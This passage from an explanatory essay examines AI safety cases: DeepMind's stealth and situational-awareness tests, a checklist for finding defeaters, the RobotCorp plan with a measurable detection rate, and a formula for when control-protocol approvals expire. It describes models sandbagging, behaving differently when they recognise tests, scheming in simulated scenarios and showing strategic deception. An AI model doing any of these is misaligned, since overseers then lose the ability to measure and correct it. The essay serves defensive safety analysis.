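The tests provided less evidence than one would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks the specific behaviours tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use. They described the deployed system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human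 reviewers, and said DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

The three counter-cases each attack something that DeepMind's conclusion depends on:

- **Test results.** The model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. The tests also record only what the model did, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and doesn't act on it.
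- **Human oversight.** DeepMind assumes that people will oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees, but it doesn't describe that oversight in practical terms. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.
- **Testing only the product.** In aviation and medicine, safety also depends on how an organisation works. Test results for one version of a model don't automatically apply to the next, and they are worth little if the testing software is faulty. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release under commercial pressure.

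The reviewers write that these counter-cases show only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion in the strong form it states, not that severe harm will occur. Some of what they ask for may be impossible to supply. They fault DeepMind for not proving that the model didn't sandbag, and they note that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities around one in a billion, which black-box tests can't establish. They also applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. They attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. But the similarity of the nine tests is a weakness by any standard.

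One of the reviewers' recommendations is that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, which would add a margin of safety. If severe harm required both, showing that one was missing would be enough, so DeepMind's logic is valid. But the reviewers worry that the model's surroundings could make up for a missing ability, for example if someone gives the model information that it could not have found for itself. An argument that the model lacks both would still hold if the surroundings made up for one of them.

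### A checklist for finding defeaters

Developers can look for many of these problems themselves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist of 19 questions, in four groups, for arguments that an AI system can't give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks.

| Group | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | invalid or circular steps, terms that change meaning, too little time to fill gaps | A test of an ability was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack it |
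| Uncertainty about the future | new attackers, unexpected uses, rare events | An attacker has AI tools that nobody else knows about |
| Completeness | links to other systems, side effects, safety cases that contradict each other | A weakness in someone else's security software undermines the system |
| Cognitive biases | confirmation bias, overconfidence, groupthink | The developers chose an unusually hard test, so a failure reveals little |

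The example of circular reasoning has the same fault as Kim's empty theorem, which assumed what it was meant to prove.

A checklist works poorly if only the team that wrote the safety case uses it, because they want the argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of criticism: from within the team, from experts elsewhere in the company, and from outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are both biased but their biases roughly cancel out.

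Barrett and colleagues also calculated how small doubts add up in a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. If the reader were only 95% confident in each, and the doubts were independent, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%. A full safety case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues think such high confidence will be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. Separate lines of argument for the same claim might help, as long as one mistake can't undermine them all.

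### Writing an assumption as a number

DeepMind's premise about oversight is hard to test because it contains no quantity, so it is unclear what to measure to show that oversight works less well on AI systems than on employees. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, when they wrote a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software.

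Their first version adopted DeepMind's premise. They later withdrew it because an assumption that can't fail provides no protection. They replaced it with a detection rate, E, which is the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company's checks catch when the person or system planting them programs at least as well as the company's best reviewer. The checks must also raise few enough false alarms for the developers to keep working. If a test gives a rate below E, the claim is false.

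The main claim requires the probability that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Half of this allowance is for harm from human malice, a quarter is for mistakes, and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, is for scheming.

Suppose the agent attempts one harmful change in the three months, and physical limits on the robots prevent harm in 99% of the cases that the software checks miss. For the claim to hold, the checks must then catch at least 99.75% of harmful changes. To show this with 95% confidence, RobotCorp would have to plant about 1,200 independent harmful changes and catch every one. The result would be valid only if the planted changes resembled what the agent would write.

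So far this is a plan. Barrett and colleagues admit that they did not derive the target of 1 in 10,000. They have not given E a value, and they list the measurements for the company's checks as "to be gathered". The RobotCorp case shows how to state an assumption so that a test could refute it, but it provides no evidence that any real company's checks are good enough.

### Calculating when an approval expires

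An engineer can express a brake's safety margin in metres per second squared. A control protocol's margin is more useful when expressed as the time left before the safety argument fails, because AI capabilities keep growing.

Suppose a protocol is adequate as long as the model can't complete tasks that take a skilled person 64 hours or more. In tests, the model manages tasks of up to 8 hours. Its developers believe that better elicitation would double this, so they put its real level at 16 hours, which is two doublings short of 64. If capability doubles every four months, the protocol stays adequate for eight months. If it doubles every two months, the protocol stays adequate for only four.

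In general, the time left is

t = D × log₂(L/(k × m)),

where D is the doubling time, L is the limit of the protocol, m is the measured level and k is the factor by which the tests understate it.

| Tests understate the level by | Real level | Time left, doubling every 4 months | Time left, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 hours | 12 months | 6 months |
| a factor of 2 | 16 hours | 8 months | 4 months |
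| a factor of 4 | 32 hours | 4 months | 2 months |
| a factor of 8 | 64 hours | none | none |

Fourfold under-elicitation removes half of the time the developers thought they had. At a factor of eight, the protocol is already inadequate on the day they approve it, so the safety conclusion flips at that value. An error in the limit has the same effect. If the protocol really fails at 32 hours instead of 64, the developers lose one doubling time, just as they would if k were twice as large.

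A change in the pace of progress affects every row except the last. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which corresponds to moving from the four-month column to the two-month column.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar idea, though Google has not published such a formula. The framework defines alert thresholds meant to trip if a model could reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer", and says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

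For the illustrative protocol, the alert threshold can be calculated. If the next assessment will be finished T months from now, the measured level must stay below

L/(k × 2^(T/D)).

With twofold under-elicitation, four months until the next assessment and a four-month doubling time, the threshold is 16 hours, and the model, at 8 hours, is well below it. With a two-month doubling time, the threshold drops to 8 hours, which the model has already reached, so the alarm should go off at once. T has to include the time to run the tests and act on them, because the model's successors keep improving in the meantime.

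### Trying to raise the measured level

The least certain number in this calculation is k. To find out how large it might be, developers can ask people who didn't design the tests to try to get better performance from the model. Google already does some of this. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), independent groups used methods of their own choosing to test an earlier version similar to the one Google released.

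Google also made its own cybersecurity tests more generous to the model. It allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The 11 include two that it solved through an unintended shortcut. Google took the cautious approach for an inability argument and counted them, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way.

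Such efforts can put a lower bound on k but not an upper bound, as with trials and the norm in SafeOpt. If an outside team raises the measured level from 8 hours to 16, k was at least 2, and another team might raise it further. Failure by several teams with different methods to improve the score is reasonable evidence that k is small, unless they all missed the same thing. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) includes the caveat "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities".

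Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing the protocol with something more capable than the model. An engineer might load the cart with twice as much sand as it will ever carry and check that it still stops. Similarly, developers would replace the model with a stronger one or a team of human experts and check whether the protocol still prevented harm. If the protocol holds against a stand-in that can do 32-hour tasks, it has a safety margin of at least one doubling for a model that can do 16-hour tasks. The developers then don't need to know the protocol's exact limit, but they still need to know how capable the model and the stand-in are.

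The RobotCorp plan includes a version of this, since E measures detection against someone at least as skilled as the best reviewer, but nobody has carried it out. A stand-in is only an approximation. Human experts are slower than an AI system and can't run as thousands of copies, and a stronger model may be worse at the task that matters even if it is better at most others. Testing with a stronger model also requires containment strong enough for that model, which Anthropic's incidents show is easy to get wrong.

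### Checking the surroundings directly

Assumptions about the surroundings are easier to test than assumptions about capability. Anthropic and its partner both believed that their test environment was offline, and apparently neither had checked. Before each run, someone who didn't build the environment could try to reach an outside address from inside it. This takes minutes and gives a clear answer. Like the switch on the floor that reveals the cart's faulty position sensor, this check doesn't depend on the belief it tests.

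In April 2026, three months before Anthropic found its error, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case described a similar failure as a possible route to severe harm. In their scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in an environment that mistakenly has too many permissions and an open internet connection. They rated this moderately plausible if a company took no additional precautions.

The reviewers also concluded that the agent in this scenario wouldn't need stealth or situational awareness, although both would help. DeepMind could therefore be right about what the model lacks and still not have ruled out the harm.

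In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues distinguish a rule from a mechanism that enforces it. The agent must have no access to the safety case or to the process that approves its work. At present only a policy forbids this access, and they list as a defeater the possibility that someone could break the policy unnoticed. Their safety case requires a mechanism to enforce the exclusion and monitoring to detect breaches. They have not yet gathered the evidence for either, which would be a record of the agent's permissions and the monitoring results.

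### What ends an approval, and what happens next

A drone's runtime monitor is useful because a particular reading triggers a particular response. Safety cases for AI systems are often vaguer about what to measure and how to respond. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover "immediate successors" of the tested models for four months. The reviewers object that this limit is informal and not tied to anything measurable. They add that AI developers are working to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate the argument, such as planning and situational awareness, because these make a model more useful.

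Google ran the same kinds of challenges again when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model solved 3 of 11 for situational awareness and 1 of 4 for stealth, and Google concluded that it had not reached the level of concern. Repeating the tests is much better than assuming that the old result still applies, but it can't correct a fault in the tests, such as the similarity of the nine awareness tests. At the time, Google considered this approach exploratory and had not set explicit criteria for accepting or rejecting a model based on these scores.

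Google's cybersecurity tests work more like an engineer's alarm. Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 harder challenges, each simulating a multi-stage attack. The model completed none of them from start to finish, and Google judged from these preliminary results that it was still below the critical level. Google kept its safeguards against misuse in place as a precaution.

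Under the 2026 framework, Google may respond to an alarm by raising the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the threshold was too cautious, but a company could also raise its own threshold for commercial reasons, so an outsider should check the decision.

In November 2025, the same framework listed stealth and situational awareness as a critical level. Google now lists an almost identically worded level as "tracked", a category for significant risks that may appear before severe ones. Google requires a safety case only at critical levels. If a model reaches the tracked level, Google will periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and if the risk is unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

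Under RobotCorp's plan, the approval lasts three months and applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the company has to validate its checks again. Until they pass, the agent may propose changes to the code but can't add them to the product, so the company still gets some benefit from it. If the company confirms that the agent has been scheming, it suspends the agent and removes the agent's recent work until someone has checked it again.

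Suspending the agent doesn't affect robots that customers already have, so the plan also includes an audit of released software and, if necessary, a recall. Until that work is complete, people near the robots depend on the physical limits for safety.

A fallback also works only if the company uses it. The 2025 checklist paper discusses the concern that developers might not shut down a profitable system. To estimate how likely this was, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing different roles. Their average estimate was 67%. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one model can easily share a mistake. RobotCorp plans to trigger a real alarm and time the response. That would reveal a slow or broken procedure, but a drill costs much less than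 a real shutdown, so it can't show what managers would do with a lot of revenue at stake.

### Where the comparison with friction breaks down

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the system running the scenarios was set up to provoke misbehaviour. The models sometimes correctly recognised that they were in a test, which typically made them act more safely but sometimes led them to misbehave.

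An engineer who knows that a sensor reads 0.5 metres too long can move the assumed wall by 0.5 metres. The test's error can't be corrected this way, because it can go in either direction and its size is unknown. Repeating the test doesn't help, since the model may recognise it every time. For the expiry calculation, the most dangerous case is a model that deliberately scores low, because k could then be very large while every outside team reports being unable to raise the score.

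Outside testers found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still considered severe harm very unlikely because it judged that the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Its assessment therefore depended mostly on the model's scores on tests of those two abilities.

Capability also has no agreed unit, whereas two laboratories that measure the friction of the same tyre on the same road should get similar values of μ and can state their margin of error. "A level of 16 hours" is incomplete without a success rate. Suppose it means that the model succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks, and that its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. It then succeeds on a third of 32-hour tasks and a fifth of 64-hour tasks. If one success at a 64-hour task is enough to cause the harm,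 the protocol is already inadequate, although the table shows eight months remaining. Tasks of the same length can also require very different skills, and a model may be far better at one kind than another.

The doubling time is the other weak point. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, so the designers of a following rule can choose a worst case and defend it. No known law sets a minimum doubling time for AI capabilities, and METR's estimates of the recent speed-up varied widely with the method. If progress slowed, developers would only retest sooner than necessary. But progress could also come in a single step. If the next model is four times as capable as the current one, both doublings in the example happen at once, and an eight-month approval would still have months left to run. RobotCorp's approval, by contrast, would lapse as soon as the company switched to the new model.
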